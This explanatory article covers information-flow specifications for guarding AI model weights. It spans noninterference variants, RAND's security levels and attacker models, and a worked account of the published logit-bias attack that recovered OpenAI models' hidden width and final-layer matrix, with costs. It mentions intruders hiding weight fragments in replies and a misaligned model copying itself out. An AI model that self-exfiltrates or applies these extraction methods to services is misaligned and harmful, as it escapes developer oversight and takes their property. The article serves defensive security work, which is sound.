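# Information-flow specifications for protecting AI model weights, and what model outputs still leak

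## Serving a model and the ways its weights can get out

An information-flow specification states precisely which information in a computer system may reach which people. For a company that runs a large AI model, the information most worth guarding is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying the developer or being monitored by it. A thief also avoids the cost of training, which is far larger than the cost of running the finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to generate about 750 words with a finished model.

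Model weights would be fairly easy to keep secret if nobody had to use them. But a company that sells access to a model uses the weights to answer customers' queries, and every useful reply depends on them. A rule that no information about the weights may ever reach a customer would forbid the service itself. A specification therefore has to define which kinds of dependence are acceptable and which count as leaks, and writing one requires a fairly exact picture of how a query is processed.

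### One query, from prompt to reply

Suppose a customer sends the prompt "The capital of France is" to a weight server, the hardware and software that hold a model's weights and use them to answer queries. A small program that does not use the weights first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. It then replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary.

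The numbers then go to an accelerator, a chip built for fast matrix multiplication (usually a GPU), for what engineers call a forward pass. The accelerator looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each token and takes these vectors through many layers of computation. Most of the work in each layer is multiplication by large tables of weights. At the end stands a single vector *h* for the last position in the text. One more multiplication, by a matrix *W* that has a row for every entry in the vocabulary, gives

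z = W h

The entries of *z* are the logits: one score for every token that could come next.

Sampling turns the scores into a choice. The software converts logits to probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where *T*, the temperature, controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. With only three possible tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software lays these end to end between 0 and 1 and draws a number from a pseudo-random generator. A draw of 0.70 lands in the second stretch, so the second token wins. The generator starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same draws. Fix the weights, prompt, settings and seed, and the reply is fixed too, apart from small rounding differences between runs.

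The server appends the chosen token to the text and runs another forward pass to choose the next one, repeating this until it reaches a stop marker or a length limit. Then it converts the tokens back to text and sends the reply. Most customers see only that text. Some interfaces also return the logarithms of the probabilities for the most likely tokens ("logprobs"). These reveal more than they might seem to, because at a temperature of 1 the difference between two tokens' logprobs is exactly the difference between their logits.

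### Where the weights sit, and how big they are

Weights can stay encrypted on disk, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them for the forward pass because the multiplication uses their actual values. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for tamper protection around the accelerator's memory and compute cores, where data is unencrypted during computation. In this design, only the accelerator decrypts the data, and it encrypts the data again before the host computer can read any of it. Simpler set-ups also leave unencrypted weights in the host's memory while the model loads.

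Serving a model increases the number of places where its weights can get out. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in GPU memory, points out that companies serve models from rented accelerators and shared data centres, and that the same weights stay in place across millions of requests. There may also be copies outside the weight server, which proofs about that server don't cover. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected that to decline.

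The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bits used for each. At 8 bits each, one trillion parameters take up 8 × 10¹² bits, or 1 terabyte. The same model takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits and half a terabyte at 4. A long text reply is a few kilobytes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the size of the weights as one of the defender's two main advantages. The other is that a model server behaves predictably, mostly multiplying matrices and outputting text. The attacker's main advantage is the enormous number of calls that customers expect to make every day.

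### Three different losses

Exfiltration means copying the weights themselves out of the system that holds them. An intruder gains administrator rights on the server, finds the plaintext weights in memory and sends them to a machine elsewhere. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes roughly this situation, in which the attacker has already compromised the server and only needs to get the data out over the network. The paper also assumes that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. To block these steps, the company can keep intruders off the machine, keep plaintext weights where the machine's software cannot read them, or set an egress limit, an enforced cap on how much data may leave in a given time.

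The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such a theft as of December 2025. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) recounts how, in October 2026, AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Anthropic said that its model weights were not compromised, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). RAND did count one and arguably two irreversible leaks of leading models, Meta's Llama in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, but those were copies that the developers had already given to outsiders, rather than copies stolen in a break-in. The lack of confirmed thefts is also only limited evidence that none have occurred, because most intrusions by sophisticated groups go on for years before anyone discovers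 them.

Model extraction needs no break-in. The attacker works out the weights, or a functionally equal model, from answers to queries. Take a toy service that returns

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

with three secret weights. A customer who sends (1, 0, 0) gets w₁ back as the answer, and two more queries finish the job. Encrypting the disk would have made no difference, and neither would a flawless operating system, because the server did exactly what its owner built it to do. Large language models are much harder to invert than this, with many nonlinear layers between prompt and reply, though the last step, z = Wh, is the same kind of linear arithmetic. What helps here is giving out fewer and coarser numbers, and limiting how many queries one customer can make.

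Distillation means training another model on a model's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities. A rival might collect a million answers to programming questions and train its own model to produce answers like them. The new model can have a different design and a tenth of the parameters, with none of its weights matching the original's. Ordinary text is enough for this, so withholding logprobs makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it. The company's remaining defences depend on who is asking, how much they ask and in what pattern. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from American models.

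Extraction and distillation differ by degree, since a very good imitation begins to look like a functionally equal model. The distinction is still useful because extraction means recovering a particular mathematical function, and one can sometimes prove how many queries that takes. No known theorem establishes whether a distilled model is useful enough to hurt the original's owner.

### Three attackers

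A specification is always defined relative to an observer, and it must state exactly what that observer can see. Three observers are enough for most purposes.

The outside customer sends queries and sees replies. The definition of this attacker has to settle whether the replies include logprobs, whether error messages count, and whether the customer has a clock. A proof that leaves out the clock doesn't cover leaks through response times. This attacker can use both extraction and distillation, and may do so without breaking a law or cracking a password.

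The neighbour or operator is an attacker who shares the model's infrastructure. A neighbour rents capacity on the same machines and may pick up traces of the model's work in shared hardware. An operator runs the host software or the building and can do much more, even attach probes to the equipment. Side channels, which leak secrets through timing, power, shared hardware state or other effects outside the intended output, matter most for this attacker. Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models behind commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks, so buyers should check which attacks a product covers.

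The intruder controls the inference software, which runs the forward pass and writes the reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* assumes that the adversary has fully corrupted the inference server, works with an outside accomplice, and has no side channels. Such an attacker can hide pieces of the weights in replies that look normal, and the accomplice can collect them as a paying customer. The intruder need not be a person, since Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a form of insider threat.

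### RAND's scale of attackers

These three differ in what they can see. RAND's scale, which most people in the field use, instead measures how capable and determined an attacker is. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the operations a system should be able to stop, and lists benchmark measures for each.

| Level | Operations the system should stop | Measures that bear on a weight server |
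|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Weights only on servers, keys in a managed store |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, caps on queries per credential |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level groups | Hardware limits on output rate, confidential computing |
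| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated storage network, formal verification of key hardware, constant inference time |

(Confidential computing uses hardware features to shield data in use from the rest of the machine, including its operator.)

The levels are based on expert judgement, drawn largely from interviews with 32 people, and the experts agreed much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

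Later work has extended the scale without changing its basic structure. Another RAND report applies it to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues, published by a separate task force in March 2026, is meant to make SL5 reachable by 2028 or 2029. It is designed for an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, well short of that level.

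The draft SL5 network has no connection to outside networks and covers development, training and internal use, so it does not cover a server that holds model weights and answers the public. A high security level also does not imply that the attacker uses an unusual point of access. A state intelligence service can open an ordinary customer account, in which case the observer to analyze is a customer with a very large budget.

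### What a formal proof adds

A specification here is a mathematical statement of what a system may and may not do. For example, it might require that, for every prompt, the only data the server sends to the network is the reply to that prompt. Testers can check this on a million prompts, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of a thousand tokens, and an attacker will look for a failure among the untested ones. A formal proof is a chain of logical steps, usually each checked by a computer program, showing that a mathematical description of the system meets the specification in every case.

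A security claim assumes that certain parts of the system work correctly. These parts are called the trusted computing base, and they commonly include the processor, its firmware and the proof-checking program. Thiergart and colleagues report that on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the host's main processor, so any claim about the accelerator's secrecy also assumes that this processor works correctly. A research design called Ascend-CC removes the main processor from the trusted computing base.

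Inference software is hard to trust because it is large and changes often, and the intruder described above fully controls it. The more promising approach is to leave it outside the trusted computing base and prove properties of a small layer underneath that confines it. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which an attacker gets data out by combining operations that are each authorised, so the proof has to cover the whole system and not just each operation separately.

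A proof also cannot fix a badly chosen specification. Even with a proof that it sends only correct answers, the server in the toy example would reveal all its weights in three queries. Noninterference, the classic property for keeping secrets, requires that changing the secret not change anything the observer can see, and the server violates it with its first reply.

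## Choosing the security property to verify

A useful weight server cannot satisfy noninterference, but most of the properties it can satisfy are noninterference with an exception. Some exceptions restrict what the server may release and others restrict only where the release happens, so two servers with "proved confidentiality" may have guarantees with little in common. A very small server can illustrate the differences. Its secret is a whole number w from 0 to 7. A customer sends a number x, and the server answers yes if x is at least w and no otherwise.

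### The two-run test

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined noninterference for groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if deleting the first group's commands from the history makes no difference to what the second group sees. Most people now use a version that compares two runs of the system. Write view(w, q) for everything the observer sees when a server with secret w receives the list of queries q. The server satisfies noninterference if

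view(w, q) = view(w′, q) for all w, w′ and q

According to Chong's *Language-Based Security*, this two-run test is essentially Cohen's "strong dependency" of 1976, so the test is older than its name. The two-run version follows from the command-deletion version if loading the weights counts as a command. If deleting that command changes nothing for customers, then servers loaded with w and w′ both look to them like a server with no weights loaded, and therefore look the same as each other.

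The threshold server fails on the input x = 3, because it answers yes when w = 2 and no when w = 5.

Any useful weight server also fails noninterference, because the property requires identical replies for every pair of weights, even a trained model and a file of zeros. Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Relaxing Noninterference* uses a login screen as the standard small example. The screen must tell users whether their guess matched the secret PIN, and that one bit already violates the property.

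### Deciding what the observer sees

The definition represents the attacker with a function called view, which Chong describes as mapping the system's history to the attacker's observations. These might be part of the memory or the power consumption. Suppose the threshold server computes its answer by counting from 0 up to w. A customer who sees only the answer learns one bit from a query, but one who can also time the response accurately learns w.

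The specification must also address queries that never return. The common form of noninterference compares two runs only if both finish, so it accepts a program that loops forever whenever its secret is positive. Because customers notice when a server hangs, a weight server needs the termination-sensitive form, which requires that either both runs finish or neither does.

Encryption causes the opposite problem, where the two-run test fails even though the operator has learned nothing usable. An operator may see encrypted weights travel from disk to accelerator, and different weights produce different ciphertext. Some versions of noninterference handle this by allowing the two views to differ as long as no attacker can tell them apart with a feasible amount of computation.

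The test uses fixed lists of queries, but for a deterministic server it also covers real customers, who read each reply before choosing the next query. As long as two runs look the same to the customer, the customer has no reason to send different queries in them, so the queries in any adaptive conversation match one of the fixed lists.

### Sampling and the seed

Because the software samples each token, a language model's server can fail the two-run test for reasons that have nothing to do with the secret. The simplest cure is to make the seed r of the random generator an explicit input, and to compare only runs that share it:

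view(w, q, r) = view(w′, q, r)

Skalka and Near (2024), in *Language-Based Security for Low-Level MPC*, write all of a cryptographic protocol's random choices on a "random tape" in advance, so each run is deterministic given the tape.

Requiring only that the same replies be possible in both runs is too weak. Suppose the threshold server draws a random number from 0 to 999. If it draws 0, it prints 0 or 1 with equal probability. Otherwise, it prints the lowest binary digit of w. Both replies are possible whatever w is, so the server passes this test, but the printed digit matches the lowest digit of w 99.95% of the time. Chong uses nearly the same program to argue for comparing whole probability distributions.

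Leaving the choice of reply open is even worse. If the specification accepts any token with nonzero probability, a malicious implementation can use the weights to choose among the acceptable tokens, so that every reply leaks a little information about the weights. Chong calls this a refinement attack. If the sampling seed is an input, only one reply is correct, except for any variation the specification allows for rounding. The seed must also come from a source that the weights cannot influence.

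Fixing the seed can be too strict, though. *Violet* (Ascari, D'Osualdo et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that draws a random bit v and publishes (h + v) mod 2, where h is secret. An observer who cannot see v learns nothing about h. But if v stays fixed, the output changes with h, so the fixed-seed test rejects a harmless program. Encryption similarly relies on hidden random values. The specification for a weight server therefore probably needs to treat the sampling seed as an ordinary input, but treat the encryption randomness as secret and compare distributions of outputs.

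### Conditional noninterference

The most direct repair keeps the two-run test and applies it to fewer pairs. Let ans(w, q) be the list of answers that the specification permits for the queries q. A server satisfies conditional noninterference if, for all w, w′ and q,

ans(w, q) = ans(w′, q) implies view(w, q) = view(w′, q)

In words, if two secrets give the same answers to the queries asked, everything else the observer sees must also match. Fredrikson gets this formula by adding to ordinary noninterference the condition that the two runs agree on the released expression. Delimited release, a well-known policy of this type, allows a list of such expressions.

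Suppose a developer changes the threshold server to print the lowest binary digit of w next to each answer, for debugging. If a customer sends x = 3 to one server with w = 4 and another with w = 5, both correctly answer no, but the first prints 0 and the second prints 1. This pair of runs refutes the property. Without the debug line, the customer sees only the answer, and the server satisfies the property.

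Three permitted answers are still enough to reveal the secret w. Suppose w is 5. The query x = 3 returns no, which leaves 4, 5, 6 and 7. Then x = 5 returns yes, which leaves 4 and 5, and x = 4 returns no, which leaves only 5.

Fredrikson defines the feasible set as the secrets that remain consistent with the observations. How fast this set shrinks depends on the permitted answers. If the server instead told customers whether x equals w, each "no" would eliminate only one candidate, and finding w could take seven queries. For a 64-bit secret, the threshold server needs 64 queries, while the equality server may need about 18 quintillion. Volpano and Smith proved a general version of this result, presented by Fredrikson, showing that a deterministic program that learns about a secret only through equality tests cannot recover every secret with a polynomial number of tests. Conditional noninterference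 does not distinguish between the two servers.

Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge this gap in their introduction, which excludes cases where someone infers unauthorised information from authorised information. They call this the aggregation problem, and it is a large part of what a company selling access to a model has to worry about.

The formula requires two models to look alike if they give the same answers to the queries that the customer actually asked. An easy mistake is to require this only of models that give the same answers to *all* queries. No two values of w give the same answers to all eight values of x, so this version has no pairs to compare, and the debug line passes. *Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) describes a similar problem for a device that signs messages. No two different internal states of the device behave identically, so any guarantee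 about identically behaving devices is empty.

Even the correct formula stops restricting the server once the answers have singled out w, because there is no other secret to compare it with. The server may then print w outright. This does no harm on the threshold server, where the customer could already have worked out w, but it does when the answers determine the secret in principle and nobody can do the calculation. For example, an RSA public key determines the private key, so a server whose permitted answer is the public key could print the private key as well and still satisfy conditional noninterference. A very long series of replies might likewise determine a language model's weights, at least up to rearrangements that don't change its outputs, without giving anyone a practical way to compute them.

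Sources describe conditional noninterference differently. In Goguen and Meseguer's paper, the property depends on which commands users have issued so far. Mullins explains it as a ban on interference except through a dedicated downgrading channel, which is closer to the next property. Skalka and Near call their version of the formula above "noninterference modulo output", which is a clearer name.

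### Intransitive noninterference

Flow rules normally chain. If the weights may influence component R, and R may influence the customer, then the weights may influence the customer. Intransitive noninterference drops that last inference, so that the weights may reach the customer only by way of R. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, developed it from earlier work by Haigh and Young, one of whose theorems Rushby argued was incorrect. For a history α of actions, the property is

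view(α) = view(purge(α))

where purge deletes every action on the weights that no later action of R could have passed on. Loading w = 5 may therefore affect the customer only after the release component has run.

The debug line breaks the property if the developer put it in a separate logger that writes straight to the customer's screen, but not if it is inside the release component.

The release component can leak the wrong information even without a debug line. Suppose it replaces w with 0 if w is even and with 7 if w is odd, then makes the usual comparison. A customer who sends x = 3 still gets a yes or no from the proper component, but the answer now reveals the lowest binary digit of the original w. Fredrikson gives a similar payroll example, in which a program copies one employee's salary over 99 others and then releases the average. Conditional noninterference detects the leak in the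 release component, provided that the permitted answer is defined using the original w. For x = 3, the permitted answer is no whether w is 4 or 5, but this server gives a different answer in each case.

*Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* (2026) gives a related definition for program code. Declassification, the deliberate release of information that depends on a secret, can make two runs of a program differ legitimately. The definition therefore requires that, at each step, the runs either still look alike or have just reached a "relevant declassification" that explains the difference. Skalka and Near show that this style of definition is not enough for protocols, because even if secrets escape only at declassification events, those events may release more than the function the parties agreed to compute.

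Intransitive noninterference and a content rule such as conditional noninterference work better together than either does alone. Intransitive noninterference limits the number of places reviewers have to look. If everything that depends on the weights has to pass through one small component, reviewers can read that component closely, and someone can prove the content rule about it.

### Information-preserving refinement

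Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2022), in *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement*, took a different approach, which borrows from cryptography. Hardware security modules are small devices that hold keys and answer requests. They asked whether someone who can only query the specification could fake everything that the real device does.

Athalye's later thesis defines this precisely. The specification is a short program that turns requests into answers, with no notion of time or wires. The implementation is the real device, described by the signals on its wires in every clock cycle. A driver translates requests into wire signals, the way a well-behaved host computer would. An emulator does the reverse job. It receives wire signals and has to produce wire signals in return, and it may query the specification but cannot look inside it. The implementation is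 an information-preserving refinement of the specification, for a given driver, if some emulator exists such that

real(implementation, driver) ≈ ideal(specification, emulator)

On the left, the observer can send requests through the driver or manipulate the device's wires directly, and can switch between the two at any time. On the right, the observer can query the specification or manipulate wires that the emulator simulates. The sign ≈ means both sides allow exactly the same sequences of inputs and outputs. The emulator also has no access to the secret input, so it cannot have the right value built into it.

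An advantage of this property is that it covers timing without separate treatment. Athalye describes a PIN checker that stops comparing at the first wrong digit. If the PIN is 1337, the guess 1234 takes slightly longer to reject than 0000. The specification returns the same error for both, so no emulator can reproduce the difference in timing, and the proof fails. The model covers only signals on the digital wires, not power consumption, heat or radio emissions.

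The threshold server with the debug line passes under Athalye's definition, because the emulator may make any number of queries. The answer no to x = 3 does not reveal whether w is 4 or 5, but the emulator can send a few more queries, find w, and print the correct digit. The property therefore guarantees that the real device reveals no more than unlimited queries to the specification would. Conditional noninterference is stricter here because it counts only the queries that the customer sent.

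Putting a query limit into the specification closes this gap. The emulator's extra queries then count toward the limit, so the observer sees the server refuse requests too early. Athalye's specification for a PIN-protected backup has a similar counter that blocks further attempts after ten wrong guesses. A weight server's limit belongs in its specification anyway, not just in the billing system, because the number of queries matters a great deal for protecting a model.

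An emulator also has to be reasonably fast. With unlimited time, it could get the RSA public key from the specification and factor it, so a device that leaked its private key would pass. Athalye disallows exponential computation but checks this by reading the emulator's code, not by formal proof. With the speed requirement, information-preserving refinement rules out this leak, which conditional noninterference allows.

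Skalka and Near prove a link between the two approaches for secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. If a protocol computes the right result and satisfies noninterference modulo output, a simulator exists for observers who follow the rules, provided it is feasible to find inputs that fit a given output. The simulator picks any such inputs and runs the protocol on them. Given x = 3 and the answer no, it could pick w = 6, run the server's own code and get a correct view. For a language model, this would mean finding weights that could have produced a given set of replies, which is close to model extraction, so proving a weight server secure would probably require building its emulator directly. That might be simple if, for instance, the server always waits a fixed time and then sends the permitted reply.

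Athalye's definition does not support randomness. The suggested workaround is to put a pseudo-random generator inside the specification and let the host computer seed it, which again makes the seed an input. A later system, Karatroc, extends the definition to true randomness. The property is also transitive, so if a circuit refines a piece of machine code and the code refines the specification, the circuit refines the specification. This makes it practical to prove a large system in layers.

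### A bound in bits

A specification can also cap how much information gets out, without listing what it is:

H(w) − H(w | view) ≤ B

Here H is entropy, the observer's uncertainty about the secret in bits, and the formula subtracts the uncertainty after the observation from the uncertainty before it. If all eight values of w are equally likely, H(w) is 3. The query x = 3 splits the values in half and leaks 1 bit. The query x = 0 leaks about 0.54 bits on average, but one time in eight the answer is yes, which reveals w completely. Chong lists other measures that may suit a defender better, including some that give certain bits more weight.

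A cap of 1 bit per query rules out the debug line, because the answer to x = 3 and the lowest binary digit together leak 2 bits. The same cap allows a server that prints the lowest digit instead of the answer, so a bound in bits is a poor description of what a server should do. It is still useful because it can hold even when nobody trusts the software that decides what to send.

### Cryptographic games

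Of the properties above, only the bound in bits limits the three-query attack. Cryptographers would start from the attack. They describe a game in which an adversary interacts with the system and tries to reach a stated goal, and they call the system secure if every efficient adversary has at most a negligible chance of winning.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, define games of this kind for developers who give users a transformed copy of a model to run themselves. In the weight-recovery game, the adversary receives the transformed copy and wins by producing weights close enough to the originals. A weight server hands out no copy, so its version of the game has to give the adversary n queries instead:

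Pr[distance(guess after n queries, w) ≤ δ] ≤ ε

Suppose the adversary's goal is to find w exactly on the threshold server, with all eight values equally likely. The best adversary succeeds with probability 1/8 without any queries, 1/4 after one, 1/2 after two and 1 after three. The server rightly fails this definition, because its answers reveal w.

Yang and colleagues regard weight-recovery security as relatively weak, since practical attacks may not need the original weights. Measuring the distance between weights can also be misleading, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, rearranges a model's matrices without changing its behaviour. A thief could therefore hold a perfect working copy and still lose a game that compares the matrices entry by entry. For a weight server, it makes more sense to compare the copy's outputs with the original's.

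Yang and colleagues define two other games. In the efficient-inference game, the adversary has to match the released model's outputs using less computation than running it takes. They tightly cap the adversary's computation because it could otherwise distil the model into one that takes less computation to run. In the indistinguishability game, the adversary sees two sets of weights trained on the same data and has to identify which one the developer released. They prove, under some assumptions about the computation required, that security in either game implies security against weight recovery.

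The indistinguishability game doesn't work for a server. An adversary who holds both candidate models can send the server one prompt, run the same prompt through each candidate and see which reply matches the server's. This makes the game equivalent to the two-run test, which a useful server fails.

So far, these games have been more useful for exposing insecure schemes than for certifying secure ones. Yang and colleagues recovered the original weights from TaylorMLP, a scheme that publishes series coefficients in place of some of a model's weights. A proof of security would normally be a reduction, which shows that anyone who wins the game could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The existing schemes that Yang and colleagues discuss have no such proof. A reduction may be even harder to find for a language model behind a query interface, because its weights come from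 training rather than from a random key generator.

### Conditional independence as a common core

Ascari and colleagues argue that, despite the many definitions, much of the field rests on one idea, conditional independence. They list all the possible pairs of a secret and an observation. The secret and the observation are independent if every possible secret can occur with every possible observation. To allow the release of a value, they group the pairs by that value and require independence within each group.

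On the threshold server with x = 3, the answer "no" puts the secrets 4, 5, 6 and 7 in one group. Without the debug line, there is nothing else to observe, so independence holds. With the debug line, the group contains the pairs (4, 0), (5, 1), (6, 0) and (7, 1), where the second number is the debug output. Independence would require all eight combinations of secret and output. Four are missing, so the debug line leaks information. For example, an observer who sees a 1 can rule out 4 and 6.

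*Violet* turns this idea into a logic for proving properties of programs, with its theory checked in the Rocq proof assistant. Changing the grouping changes the policy. For instance, to keep a secret until its release, *Violet* requires independence at every point in the program's log, not only at the end. This rules out a program that prints a value before declaring it released. *Violet* can also express timing leaks and policies that change while a program runs. For deterministic programs that release nothing, independence is the same as noninterference.

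The unification is convincing for policies about what a program releases and when, but it does not cover everything above. *Violet* accounts for which values are possible but not how likely they are, so it would accept the printed digit that is right 99.95% of the time. Skalka and Near's noninterference modulo output accounts for probabilities by requiring that, once the observer knows the permitted outputs, the remaining observations do not change the odds on any secret. Neither version measures how long an attacker would have to compute, so games and efficient emulators are still needed.

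### Which property answers which attacker

Plain noninterference is a realistic goal only against a neighbour on shared hardware, because that attacker isn't supposed to receive any model outputs. But the length of a reply depends on the weights, and a neighbour may notice how long the accelerator stays busy. The specification must either require the system to hide the reply length or list it as released information.

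If an intruder takes over the inference software, a theorem about the original software no longer applies. Intransitive noninterference still helps if the release component runs where the intruder cannot modify it. But the intruder controls that component's input and can hide pieces of the weights in plausible replies, so the specification must also limit how many bits can leak.

| Attacker | Property to aim for | What it leaves open |
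|---|---|---|
| Customer looking for anything beyond the permitted reply | Conditional noninterference, or information-preserving refinement with a query limit; include a clock in the view | Everything the replies themselves reveal |
| Customer calculating the weights from replies | Weight-recovery game with query access, comparing outputs | Needs a hardness assumption that fits trained models |
| Customer training an imitation | None of these | Permitted replies are all the imitator needs |
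| Neighbour on the same hardware | Plain two-run test | Reply lengths, unless the server hides them |
| Operator who sees encrypted weights | Two-run test against an observer with limited computing power | Physical effects outside the view |
| Intruder in the inference software | Intransitive noninterference with a protected release component, plus a bound in bits | Which bits get out |

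## What query answers reveal about the weights

The toy service with three secret weights lost them in three queries because each correct reply was a linear equation. In general, a linear model with n inputs has n weights and usually one constant, so n + 1 well-chosen replies determine it completely. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this against the commercial prediction services of the time. Many of these services offered logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability:

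p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

The services returned p to many digits. Since log(p / (1 − p)) equals w·x + b, the equations are linear again. Copying one model on Amazon's service took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy's output matched the original's on every input tested. The researchers had trained the models they attacked themselves, in their own accounts. When a service returned only a class label, the attacks needed up to 100 times more queries, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

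In a large language model, this algebra applies only to the last step, z = Wh.

### The last layer, worked with five tokens

The length of the hidden vector *h* is the model's hidden width, d, which is several thousand in large models. Take a model with 5 tokens and a width of 2, whose secret matrix *W* has the rows

(1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, −1)

Suppose for now that the interface returns all five logits. The customer sends three prompts, which happen to produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The customer sees neither these nor *W*, only the replies:

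z₁ = (1, 2, 3, 4, −1)

z₂ = (3, 1, 4, 7, 2)

z₃ = (2, −1, 1, 3, 3)

The third reply is the second minus the first. Every reply is a combination of the two columns of *W*, so all replies lie on one plane in five-dimensional space, and any two that point in different directions span it. A customer who keeps sending prompts and never finds a third independent reply learns that the width is 2.

With a real model, the attacker collects slightly more than d replies and applies singular value decomposition, which splits a table of numbers into independent directions and gives the size of each. Rounding makes the sizes after the d-th tiny instead of zero, so the attacker finds d by looking for where the sizes drop sharply.

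The same replies also give the matrix, in a disguised form. Writing z₁ and z₂ side by side as columns produces a matrix with the rows

(1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4), (4, 7), (−1, 2)

This matrix equals *WG*, where the columns of *G* are the first two hidden vectors. Its entries differ from those of *W*, but all the linear relations between the token rows are the same. For example, the third row is the sum of the first two in both matrices. *WG* can therefore be used to predict logits without recovering *W*. If a new prompt gives logits of 4 and 3 for the first two tokens, the other three must be 7, 11 and 1.

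Further queries cannot reveal *G*, because a model with last layer *WG* and hidden vectors *G*⁻¹*h* gives exactly the same logits, and the earlier layers of a transformer (the standard design for language models) can be adjusted to produce those vectors. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) proves that exact recovery of *W* is therefore impossible. The normalization step in most models, which rescales the hidden vector to a standard length, narrows the possibilities for *G* to rotations and reflections, but the paper's efficient algorithm recovers *W* only up to an arbitrary invertible *G*.

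### What it cost on production models

No production interface known to Carlini and colleagues returned full logits. In early 2024, however, OpenAI's returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens, and customers could set a logit bias, a number that the server adds to a chosen token's logit before computing probabilities. Together these were enough. Let R be the most likely token. The attacker adds a large bias B to some other token i, which pushes it into the top five, and reads the logprobs yᵢ and y_R. The conversion to logprobs subtracts the same amount from both, so

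zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Each query can lift four tokens this way, with R as the reference. The attacker learns the differences between logits but not the constant they share. These differences are enough to find the width, and to find the matrix up to a shift shared by all its rows.

Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed the widths they found.

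| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Extracting the ada matrix took fewer than 20 million queries. After the best-fitting choice of *G*, the typical error in an extracted entry for ada or babbage was below 0.0007. For comparison, a randomly initialized matrix is off by about 0.02 on open models. The method also found the width to within 1 for five of six open models, including LLaMA 65B, and anyone can check these results. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but uses only 757 directions at its default precision.

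Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only push the count up. They also estimated that once an attacker knows the disguised matrix, getting a full output from a model of this size takes about 800 calls instead of 25,000.

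### How much of the model this is

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, give a parameter count for a typical modern transformer with V tokens, width d and L layers. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, each layer has about 13d² parameters, and the model also has an input table and an output matrix of Vd parameters each. The output matrix's share of the total is therefore

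Vd / (2Vd + 13Ld²) = V / (2V + 13Ld)

In a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the last layer holds 5.3% of about 7.8 billion parameters. With the same vocabulary, 120 layers and a width of 16,384, it holds 0.4% of about 420 billion. Models that divide their layers into many specialized "experts" can have more parameters at the same width, and a trillion-parameter model with a width of 16,384 would have about 0.16% of its parameters in the last layer.

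The attack recovers a small part of a large model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning that part, and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer below. But the width gives a rough idea of the model's size, and the disguised matrix identifies the model. Finlayson and colleagues propose using the matrix to detect unannounced updates, or a provider secretly serving someone else's model.

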